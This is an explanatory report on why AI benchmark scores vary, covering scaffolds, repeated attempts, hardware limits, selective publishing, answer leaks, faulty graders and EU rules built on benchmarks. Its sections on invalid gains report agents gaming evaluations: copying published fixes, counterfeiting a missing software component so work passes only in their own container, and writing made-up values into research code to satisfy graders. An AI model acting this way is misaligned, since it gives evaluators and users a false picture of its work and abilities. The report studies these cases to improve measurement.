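| GPT-5.4 | 77.3 | 54.8 | +22.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 | 78.2 | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.1 | 63.8 | +6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 74.6 | +4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1 | 80.4 | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3 | 74.4 | −8.1 |

The two largest differences in the table come mostly from something that lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini in Terminus 2, perhaps the scaffold itself or a setting such as reasoning effort. In the retrying study's bare scaffold, which provides only a command line, GPT-5.4 solved 75.3% of the same tasks and GPT-5.4 mini solved 59.4%. OpenAI's Codex added only two points for the full model and about seven for the mini version. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.9% in the bare scaffold, practically the same as in Claude Code.

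### Letting an agent design the scaffold

People used to improve scaffolds by reading failed runs and editing the code by hand. Lin and colleagues handed this work to AI agents, all running GPT-5.4. Each round had four steps:

1. One agent attempted every Terminal-Bench task at least twice.
2. A second agent read the logs and reported why attempts had failed or succeeded.
3. A third edited the scaffold and wrote down which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break.
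4. The next round's results showed whether those predictions were right, and the system undid edits that hadn't worked.

The agent editing the scaffold couldn't change the grader, switch models or raise the reasoning budget. After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the best scaffold had raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77%. Codex scored 71.9% under the same conditions.

The editing agent was much better at predicting which tasks its changes would fix than which they would break. About 34% of the fixes it predicted occurred, five times the rate for random guesses. Of the breakages it predicted, 12% occurred, twice the rate for random guesses.

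Papers on other automated searches report bigger gains. *AutoSaddler* (2026) describes a search that raised the score on a set of Terminal-Bench development tasks from 52.6% to 73.7%. Two rival methods reached 63.2% and 57.9%. All four percentages would fit a set of 19 tasks, and if so, the 21-point gain was four tasks and the lead over the better rival was two.

*StarHarness* (2026) tested a similar search on three benchmarks of office and IT work. Its scaffold scored 13.8 to 22.3 points higher than one whose prompt had been tuned automatically, and cost 17% to 53% less per task. The two started from different scaffolds, Stirrup and Pi, so the search may not account for the whole difference.

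### Refinement loops on ARC-AGI

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 suit automatic retrying unusually well because their worked examples provide a fairly reliable check without revealing the answer. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one colored grid becoming another, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, identifies the *refinement loop* as its main theme. A refinement loop repeatedly improves a candidate solution to one puzzle using feedback. In a typical version, the model writes a program for the rule, the scaffold runs it on the worked examples, and the model corrects the program until it gets them all right.

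The startup Poetiq built a loop of this kind around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize tested the model with and without it in 2025:

| System | Score (%) | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31 | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54 | $31 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without a loop | 37.6 | $2.20 |

The loop added 23 points and multiplied the cost by 38. Poetiq reported about the same accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly $60 per puzzle. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from the loop's design, because the plain models might also have solved more puzzles with $31 worth of repeated attempts.

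ARC Prize lists such systems in a separate category, "Model Refinements," so readers can compare them with the plain model. It counts a score as verified only if the score comes from a hidden test set and ARC Prize's own verification process. The main leaderboard also leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Teams on the separate community leaderboard must publish working code and contribute a new idea. ARC Prize collects their self-reported scores but doesn't display them, because it considers such scores untrustworthy.

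Teams can't tune a refinement scaffold to the exact puzzles in a hidden test set, but they can still tune it to the type of puzzle. ARC Prize noted in 2025 that the refinement scaffolds it had seen were domain-specific.

Such tuning can fail completely on an unfamiliar task. The Decoder reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games with no instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built scaffold scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't.

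A scaffold that adapts during play does much better. Wang, Zhu and colleagues let agents write their own notes, skills and tools while they played the 25 public games. One tool, for example, showed what had changed between two frames. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, this raised Claude Opus 4.8 from 43.3 to 77.5 points and GPT-5.6 Terra from 21.1 to 38.2. The score compares an agent's efficiency with that of human players. Claude Opus 4.8 improved in 19 of the 25 games, so the gain didn't come from one or two lucky discoveries.

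### When a locked scaffold hides ability

The clearest case of too little elicitation comes from CORE-Bench, the benchmark on reproducing published research. HAL ran every model there in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent. In November 2025 it listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 42%, below the older Claude Opus 4.1 at 51%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the newer model in a scaffold based on Claude Code and got 78%, solving 16 more of the 45 tasks.

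The HAL team confirmed the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. It also found that the automatic grader had rejected valid answers to eight tasks, and it removed another task because its data were no longer online. These corrections raised the score from 78% to 95%.

The change of scaffold therefore explains the first 36 points of the jump from 42% to 95%, and corrected grading explains the other 17. Comparing 42% with 95% would exaggerate the scaffold's effect, because HAL calculated the 42% under the old grading rules.

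A larger budget doesn't seem to explain the 36-point gap. *CORE-Bench Hard*, HAL's results page, lists the Claude Code run at $87. The two runs that scored 42% cost $153 and $169. One of them used a higher reasoning setting, which made no difference to the score.

The effect varied widely between models:

| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
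| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 |

The HAL team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. Either effect could produce a ranking in which the older Opus model wins.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 82.1% with CORE-Agent, which complicates both explanations. Differences in the tasks and grading may account for part of the rise from 42%, but the result also suggests that some detail of HAL's original setup was at fault and that this type of scaffold can work well with the model. A safety evaluator who saw only the original score would have seriously underestimated what the model could do.

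### The same agent on a bigger computer

Even with the model and scaffold fixed, an agent's score depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allocations of memory and processing power. The strictest shut down any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended amounts, even for a moment, and the most generous had no cap. The model scored six points higher with no cap than with the strictest limits.

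Most of this gain came from the extra resources letting the agent use approaches it couldn't use before, rather than from preventing crashes. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amounts cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts, but the score didn't clearly improve, because most of the attempts that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Raising it further cut these failures by another 1.6 percentage points, while the score rose by almost four.

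In one task, for example, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of Python packages, which, under a tight memory limit, uses up the memory before they write any code. Others code the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. The memory limit can therefore determine which AI model scores higher.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.5 points. Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leads under three points unless they know the setups match.

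The programming interface used to access a model can affect its score more than the hardware does. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench.

### Exam questions barely respond

In GPQA Diamond, the model only has to answer 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on it with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences weren't statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

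Developers' own results on this benchmark also agree with independent ones. Epoch AI compared its scores for eight leading models with scores the developers had published or, in one case, endorsed. The developers' scores were 0.7 points higher on average, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant. GPT-5, for example, scored 85.7% according to OpenAI and 84.5% in Epoch's test.

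With so few questions, an advantage of two or three points could easily go unnoticed, but a gap as large as those on Terminal-Bench or CORE-Bench would have been obvious. A multiple-choice question gives the scaffold little to do, since there are no files to find, commands to run or long history to summarize. Epoch adds that prompts made more difference with older models. Modern reasoning models work through a question step by step without being told to.

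### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

If a better scaffold brings out real ability, it should also help on tasks that its builders never used. Lin and colleagues tuned their scaffold on the same 89 tasks that produced the 77%, and chose the best of ten rounds by its score on those tasks. Both choices tend to inflate the result.

Lin and colleagues ran two more checks without changing the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two more tasks out of 500, while using 12% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench, it also raised the scores of three models from other developers by 5.1 to 10.1 points. They conclude that the scaffold contains general engineering experience. But the other models attempted the same 89 tasks, so their gains show only that the scaffold isn't specific to GPT-5.4. Only the SWE-bench check used new tasks, and there the scaffold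 used fewer tokens but barely improved accuracy.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether scaffolds found on some Terminal-Bench tasks transfer to others. They ran the same kind of search on 45 tasks, used ten more to choose the best scaffold, and kept 34 for the final test. The three models averaged 63.2% on those 34 tasks both before and after the search.

This is a warning about the method, but it doesn't prove that the 7.3-point gain wasn't real. The repeat used fewer rounds and fewer attempts per task, and left out a component that collects ideas from public sources. Even when the search and the scoring used the same tasks, the average gain was only about two points, so there was little improvement to carry over to other tasks. With 34 tasks and two runs, the repeat could also have missed a gain of a few points.

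The repeat also showed that five separate attempts beat the automated search on a similar budget. That comparison favors repeated attempts in one respect, because a good scaffold found by the search would cost nothing extra to reuse, while five attempts cost five times as much as one on every new task. Reuse only helps, however, if the scaffold works on new tasks.

There is better evidence that ordinary commercial scaffolds, which developers build for general use, give a modest benefit on new tasks. For *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) wrote 284 new tasks in which agents answer questions about code, write tests or reorganize programs. They ran four models both in their developers' scaffolds and in mini-SWE-agent. The developers' scaffolds added 5.5 points for GPT-5.4, 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 3.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each score has a margin of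 error of about three points, so no single gain is very certain, but all four are positive.

### Models trained for their own scaffold

Part of that benefit may come from training. A developer can train a model inside its native scaffold, where it learns the scaffold's tools and conventions. The model then scores higher there without necessarily being better anywhere else. This is a real gain for someone who uses Claude Code every day, but the score overstates how well the model will work in another company's software. A neutral scaffold has the opposite problem, because the model scores lower without the tools it learned to use.

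We can't tell from the scores alone whether a gain comes from this kind of training or from good scaffold design. Developers' scaffolds help their own models more often than not, but there are exceptions. On CORE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 did better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, but the later Claude Opus 4.1 did worse. Gemini 3 Pro scored eight points lower in Google's own scaffold than in Terminus 2.

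### When the next model does it alone

Many scaffold gains are short-lived. Poetiq's loop reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2 in early December 2025. Later that month, OpenAI reported 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro at its highest effort setting, according to IntuitionLabs. The new model used no outside loop, although it did a lot of internal reasoning. ARC Prize had predicted that general versions of these loops would move into commercial models.

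The same happened on Terminal-Bench. The best outside teams got Claude Opus 4.6 to between 75% and 80% on version 2.0, though the top entry included downloaded solutions. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports that on the corrected version, using the plain Terminus 2 scaffold, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 87.6%. The corrections account for some of the difference, but they raised Claude Opus 4.6's score in Terminus 2 by less than a point.

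The earlier gains were still real. Anyone using Poetiq's loop could solve more puzzles with Gemini 3 Pro, and a safety evaluator would have wanted to know that. Scaffolds can also show early what the next models will do unaided. Their gains are less useful for predicting a lasting advantage, because the same scaffold may add little to a newer model. Codex led Terminus 2 by 22.5 points with GPT-5.4 and by 5.2 with GPT-5.5. With GPT-6 Astra, Snorkel AI lists 87.4% in Codex and Vals AI lists 87.3% in Terminus 2. Scores near the maximum leave less room for a gap, but the gap also shrank in log-odds, from about 1.0 to 0.3 and then to almost nothing.

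In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas proposed a common unit for such improvements. The *compute-equivalent gain* is how many times more computing power a developer would need in training to get the same improvement. If a technique raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and a model trained with five times the computing power would also score 50%, the technique has a compute-equivalent gain of five. They estimated from published results alone that most of the techniques they reviewed had gains of more than five, and some more than twenty. The techniques included fine-tuning, which retrains the model, as well as prompts, tools and scaffolds.

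Those estimates come from an earlier generation of models. Newer experiments measure gains in points or money, which researchers can observe directly, rather than in training compute, which developers rarely publish. The closest successor is probably Gundlach and colleagues' price comparison, in which choosing a good scaffold is equivalent on some benchmarks to about two years of falling prices. A single multiplier would also be misleading today, because the Codex results show that a scaffold's benefit can almost disappear within two generations of models.

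## How can a score rise without any gain in ability?

A better scaffold helps a model do better work, but a score can also rise when the work is no better, because a company published only its luckiest result, the agent found a copy of the answers, or the grader made mistakes. These invalid gains range from a point or two to over 20 points, which is more than twice the usual difference between two competent scaffolds.

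### Publishing the best of several results

Suppose a company builds ten equally good versions of a chatbot, tests them all privately on a leaderboard and publishes only the highest score. Every measurement contains some random error, so the winner is the luckiest version, and its score is probably too high.

The size of this bias depends on s, the standard deviation of the measurement error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of n scores exceeds the true score on average by

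s × n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

Here x is an error measured in units of s, φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that an error falls below x. Φ(x)^(n−1) is the chance that all the other versions score lower, and the factor n is included because any version could score highest.

| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s |
| 4 | 1.03s |
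| 10 | 1.54s |
| 27 | 2.00s |
| 50 | 2.25s |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few versions. A more precise test also reduces the bias, because it makes s smaller.

This kind of selection caused a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed about two million votes on 243 models. They also sampled the site between January and March 2025 and found 27 unnamed model versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Providers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they abandoned. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

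To see how much luck could affect a score, researchers entered one Cohere model on a leaderboard twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the margins of error overlap. Margins of about 21 points imply a standard error of about 11, so the scores of two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a provider that can hide the lower of two such scores and publish the higher one would gain about six points on average from luck alone.

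The two sides disagree more about the effect of testing many versions. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent simulation results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. A 100-point gain from ten versions would require a standard deviation of 65 points in the versions' scores, six times the error in the experiment with identical copies.

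LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula gives a similar answer. If each version receives 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error s is about six points, and the best of 50 versions should score about 14 points too high, or slightly less once ties are included. An 11-point lead is small, since the leading model would win about 51.6% of votes against the other.

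The bias shrinks as people vote on the published version, because those new votes played no part in choosing it. If the Arena weights old and new votes equally, 3,000 new ones would cut an 11-point bias to 5.5. If a provider tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena plans to label the score "provisional" until it has 2,000 new votes.

Versions of a model usually differ in quality, so choosing among them can also bring a real improvement. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help providers find their best model. If the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of t and the measurement error has a standard deviation of s, on average t²/(s² + t²) of the winner's apparent advantage is real. With t at 20 points and s at six, 92% of the advantage is real.

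However, the real part is an advantage with Arena voters, which may not extend to other uses. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the gain on the Arena itself, but it shows that the benefits of such training can be narrow.

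The submitter is responsible for choosing a lucky score, and the leaderboard is responsible for letting the submitter hide the others. LMArena says it published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any provider may test as many versions as its capacity allows. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs, so labs used private testing very unevenly even if the rules were the same for everyone. Readers could not have learned any of this from the published ranking alone.

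The same selection is possible on coding benchmarks, where no new votes come in to correct it. For *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) ran seven open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified five times each. Their error estimates imply that a single run has a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.8 points, so publishing the best of ten runs would add roughly one to three points. That is smaller than many scaffold effects, but records in summer 2025 rose by only about one point at a time.

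Mislabeling a score can inflate it far more. DeepSeek-V3-0324, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 39.7% of the tasks in an average run (pass@1), but 57.4% at least once in five runs (pass@5). Repeated attempts are legitimate if the agent has to choose which answer to submit, but reporting the pass@5 score as pass@1 would add 17.7 points. Badertdinov and colleagues list such mislabeling as a risk when teams report their own results, though they don't estimate how often it happens. Readers could detect it from full logs of every run.

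### Finding the published fix

The human solutions to SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are online. While repairing the benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published fixes word for word on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks.

The model copied on 351 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, but it could solve about two-thirds of those without copying. The other 114 represent 15.6 points on the benchmark, so treating all 351 as invalid gains would exaggerate the effect threefold. Even 114 may be slightly too high, because some successful runs would fail on a second attempt by chance.

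SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair, found a larger effect. Dan and colleagues report that blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. So few changes in the other direction suggest that luck explains little of the drop. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, the net loss was about 23 percentage points.

How much a leak matters depends on how often a model uses it. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25. So an open network doesn't mean that a model copies most of its solutions.

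Models can also find fixes in a project's stored history, even without internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions this way.

Agents that come across a benchmark's answers don't always use them. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent encountered the correct answer in a published dataset or paper. In some of them, the agent noticed this and carried on with the task.

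The benchmark's builders and the model share responsibility for copied fixes, because the builders left the answers where the model could find them and the model used them. Searching for an existing fix is reasonable unless the instructions forbid it, but the score then misleads readers who take it as evidence that the model can fix bugs nobody has fixed yet.

Dan and colleagues report that some agents faked a software component they needed when the closed network kept them from downloading it. The agents made the counterfeit outside the patch, so their work passed in the container they had been using but failed in a clean one. This happened with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling, and it affected only a few tasks.

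Logs can show that an agent copied an answer, but not whether it could have solved the task without copying. To measure how much copying raised the score, someone has to block access to the answers and run the tasks again. A locked scaffold does not help if it gives every model the same access to the answers, and it may favor the models that search for them most often.

### Remembering the fix from training

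Blocking the network doesn't remove answers that a model learned in training. OpenAI cited growing contamination of this kind when it stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

The usual check is to test models on tasks created after their release. Badertdinov and colleagues built SWE-rebench to do this. Their software collects new tasks from GitHub, records when each problem and its fix appeared, and marks scores that include tasks older than the model. Every model runs in the same simple scaffold, so scaffold differences can't explain the results.

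DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified but 21.3% on tasks from March and April 2025. Leaked answers can't be assumed to explain the whole 18.4-point drop, because the new tasks come from different projects and some may be impossible to solve from their descriptions, since no person checked each one.

Comparing two models on both sets of tasks partly avoids this problem. DeepSeek-V3-0324 led the version from the previous December by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, but trailed it by 0.6 points on the March and April tasks. The improvement might therefore have been limited to the older, public benchmark. But the later version also led by 2.6 points on SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025. Those tasks predate its release, so it could have seen them in training, but a lead of a few points on a small set of tasks could also be luck.

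These results are consistent with contamination, but they don't show how large its effect was. The model's developer controls the training data, so it can best remove benchmark tasks. A leak can be accidental, because the same public code is useful for training and for building benchmarks.

### Test questions among the examples

A scaffold can also contain the answers. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, came with an official agent whose prompt included worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues found that some of these examples were tasks from the test.

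They had spent about $1,000 on the affected runs before they searched the logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search agents' logs, and found the overlap. *TAU-bench Airline*, their results page for the benchmark's airline tasks, records that the agent was removed on December 8, 2025.

The fault was in the benchmark's official software. The models were following the examples in their prompts, and Kapoor and colleagues had no obvious reason to distrust an agent that came with the benchmark. Running every model in this scaffold wouldn't have solved the problem, because the examples would have given all of them the same test questions.

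Nobody has measured how much the overlap raised scores. Doing so would require rerunning the same agent with clean examples. Comparing it with another agent wouldn't isolate the effect, because legitimate differences between scaffolds can also change scores greatly on this benchmark. The remaining results list o4-mini at high reasoning effort at both 56% and 18%, apparently in two different scaffolds. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that a single model's score varied by up to 26.7 points across four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench.

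### Faulty tests and graders

Grading errors can raise or lower a score. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and discarded 89. The table groups these 480 tasks by main fault and shows whether each fault usually raises or lowers the score.

| Main fault | Tasks | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or test environment | 247 | Lowers it |
| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 141 | Lowers it |
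| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Lowers it |
| Tests miss part of the work | 34 | Raises it |
| Instructions give away part of the answer | 22 | Raises it |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

Faults that lower scores affected 403 tasks, about seven times as many as faults that raise scores did. So the large number of faulty tasks doesn't mean that models were scoring too high.

In one task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test expected "Sample" but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app" instead. Every system failed the original version. After the engineers clarified the instructions, all five systems they tested solved the task.

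Another task had the opposite problem. The solver had to write a cache, which stores data so that a program can retrieve it quickly, but the tests checked only how the code handled errors. A cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

Not all 480 tasks were unusable. For 223, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for example to run fewer unrelated tests. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% uses a stricter standard. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post about another full audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

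Strong agents help find these faults because they produce reasonable solutions that a bad test rejects. Dan and colleagues ran four systems on every task and had an AI judge examine the failures. This identified 39 suspect tasks that an earlier comparison of the instructions, tests and solutions had missed. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the suspected faults, and rejected them for 45 tasks. To check a corrected instruction, an engineer who hadn't seen the original task had to solve the task from the new text alone.

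Repairing a grader can raise a score even if the agent's work stays the same. In 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, the old grader failed because the agent had edited a file that the hidden tests also needed to change. The new grader handles such edits correctly. A higher score on the repaired benchmark may therefore not reflect progress, though in these cases the old score was misleading.

The benchmark's builders are responsible for faults like these. No published comparison shows how many points the SWE-Bench Pro repairs added for a given set of patches. For Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, correcting the grading raised the score about half as much as changing the scaffold did. Leaks and bad tests can also offset each other, so a model that copied some answers and lost credit for some correct ones could end up with roughly the right score.

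A grader can be so poor that the score hardly depends on the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data source. Two frontier models each averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a simple script with no AI model scored 96.8.

There were two causes. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, which was most of the work meant to test the model. The grader then checked the answer's format and the agent's own account of its work, but never compared the records with the correct ones. Invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct records.

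The researchers then made the models do this work themselves and graded the records for accuracy. After these changes, scores for eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974. Both changes were needed, because the better grader still gave every model the same score when used with the old scaffold, and the old grader missed many of the models' mistakes.

ComtradeBench is artificial and most benchmarks are probably not this bad, but other benchmark builders could easily run the same check by scoring a script that uses no model. If the script scores nearly as high as the best models, the benchmark can't be used to distinguish those models from the script.

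### Passing the tests without finishing the job

Even when the tests are correct, an agent can pass them without doing the task. Kapoor and colleagues saw this on CORE-Bench, where agents are supposed to rerun a published study's code. When the code wouldn't run, one agent wrote made-up values into it. Others guessed the results or looked for them in the text of the code. These shortcuts come from the models, though a grader that checks only the final answers makes them possible. Kapoor and colleagues found the shortcuts by searching the logs, but didn't estimate how much they raised the scores.

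An honest attempt can also pass the tests but be unsuitable for use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

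Reviewers sometimes reject good work, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. The reviewers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34%, for example, into 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24.2 points lower on average than under the automated tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without it.

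The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the reported problem or because they broke other code, so the benchmark had given credit for repairs that didn't work. Other rejected patches worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions. Calling these gains invalid would be too harsh, since SWE-bench measures whether a patch passes the tests, not whether a maintainer would accept it. But a score of 60% doesn't mean the model can finish 60% of such jobs.

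METR expects that better prompts and other elicitation could solve many of the remaining problems, so it doesn't treat the difference as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after review. The maintainers made the review more lenient by ignoring the projects' usual requirement to include new tests.

A 24-point difference is larger than most scaffold effects, but it doesn't necessarily affect the trend. If the tests overstated every model's usefulness by the same amount, progress from one model to the next would still be real. METR estimates that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted approval rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the true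 difference could easily be zero.

The tests can also miss real improvements. METR found that the progress from Claude 4 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, which SWE-bench doesn't measure.

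## Can regulators use third-party leaderboards to judge frontier capability?

Third-party leaderboards can help regulators decide which models to examine more closely. They are much less reliable for ruling a model out, because even a capable model can score low if the scaffold is unsuitable, the budget is small or the developer wanted a low score. A regulator that trusts a misleading score may leave a dangerous model untested or put heavy obligations on a harmless one.

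### Where benchmark scores carry legal weight

Benchmarks have their clearest legal role in the European Union. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models. These developers have to evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools that include benchmarks. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.

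For now, the amount of computing used in training decides most cases. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual computer calculations). The European Commission may add benchmarks to this test, but as of July 27, 2026, the text specifies no benchmark or passing score. Under *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, any benchmark the Commission adds should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and risk.

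The computing threshold dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note in which the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission therefore seems more likely to adjust the computing threshold than to adopt a benchmark test soon.

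The Commission can also designate individual models as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These criteria, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, include the model's size, training data, computing power, benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools. Because the scaffold supplies the tools, the criteria cover more than the trained network. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also warns that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risk through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding".

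The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties for general-purpose AI models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which in the Code also covers fine-tuning. At a minimum, their elicitation must match both what likely misusers could do with the model and the scaffolds and tools that signatories expect it to run with.

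Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI as having signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

The Code also gives developers a legal benefit for low benchmark scores. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model if it scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and there is no other sign of greater risk. The developer then doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators or publish a summary of its safety report for that model.

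Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

American law gives benchmarks no comparable role. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and places its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also relies on computing power and revenue. At the federal level, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models before release. The government could then test the models directly, without relying on a public leaderboard.

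### Triggering legal duties

A threshold based on benchmark scores could cover a capable model that took little computing power to train and exempt a weak one that took a lot. But someone would have to decide which scaffold's scores count toward the threshold.

ShellBench, which tests models on everyday tasks in five ready-made scaffolds, shows how much depends on that decision. Suppose a regulator classified any model scoring 60% or more as having high-impact capabilities. This threshold is hypothetical, and ShellBench doesn't measure danger, but the scores are those Koc and colleagues published.

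| Scaffold | GPT-6.1 Sol (%) | Claude Opus 5.5 (%) | Models at 60% or above, of those tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 63.0 | 49.3 | 4 |
| Pi | 62.6 | 45.4 | 3 |
| Hermes | 64.7 | 49.3 | 4 |
| Codex | 63.6 | 45.1 | 4 |
| Claude Code | 53.2 | 45.6 | 1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra pass in four of the five scaffolds but fail in Claude Code, Sol by almost seven points. Gemini 4 Carbon passes in three. A regulator that tested models only in Claude Code would impose duties on just one company, Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.2 scores 63% there. Claude Opus 5.5 fails in all five scaffolds, so the choice among them doesn't change its result.

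Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because at any threshold between about 31% and 65%, at least one model passes in some scaffolds and fails in others. At 50%, for example, the four leading models pass in every scaffold, but Muse Wonder Full passes in Pi and fails in the other four.

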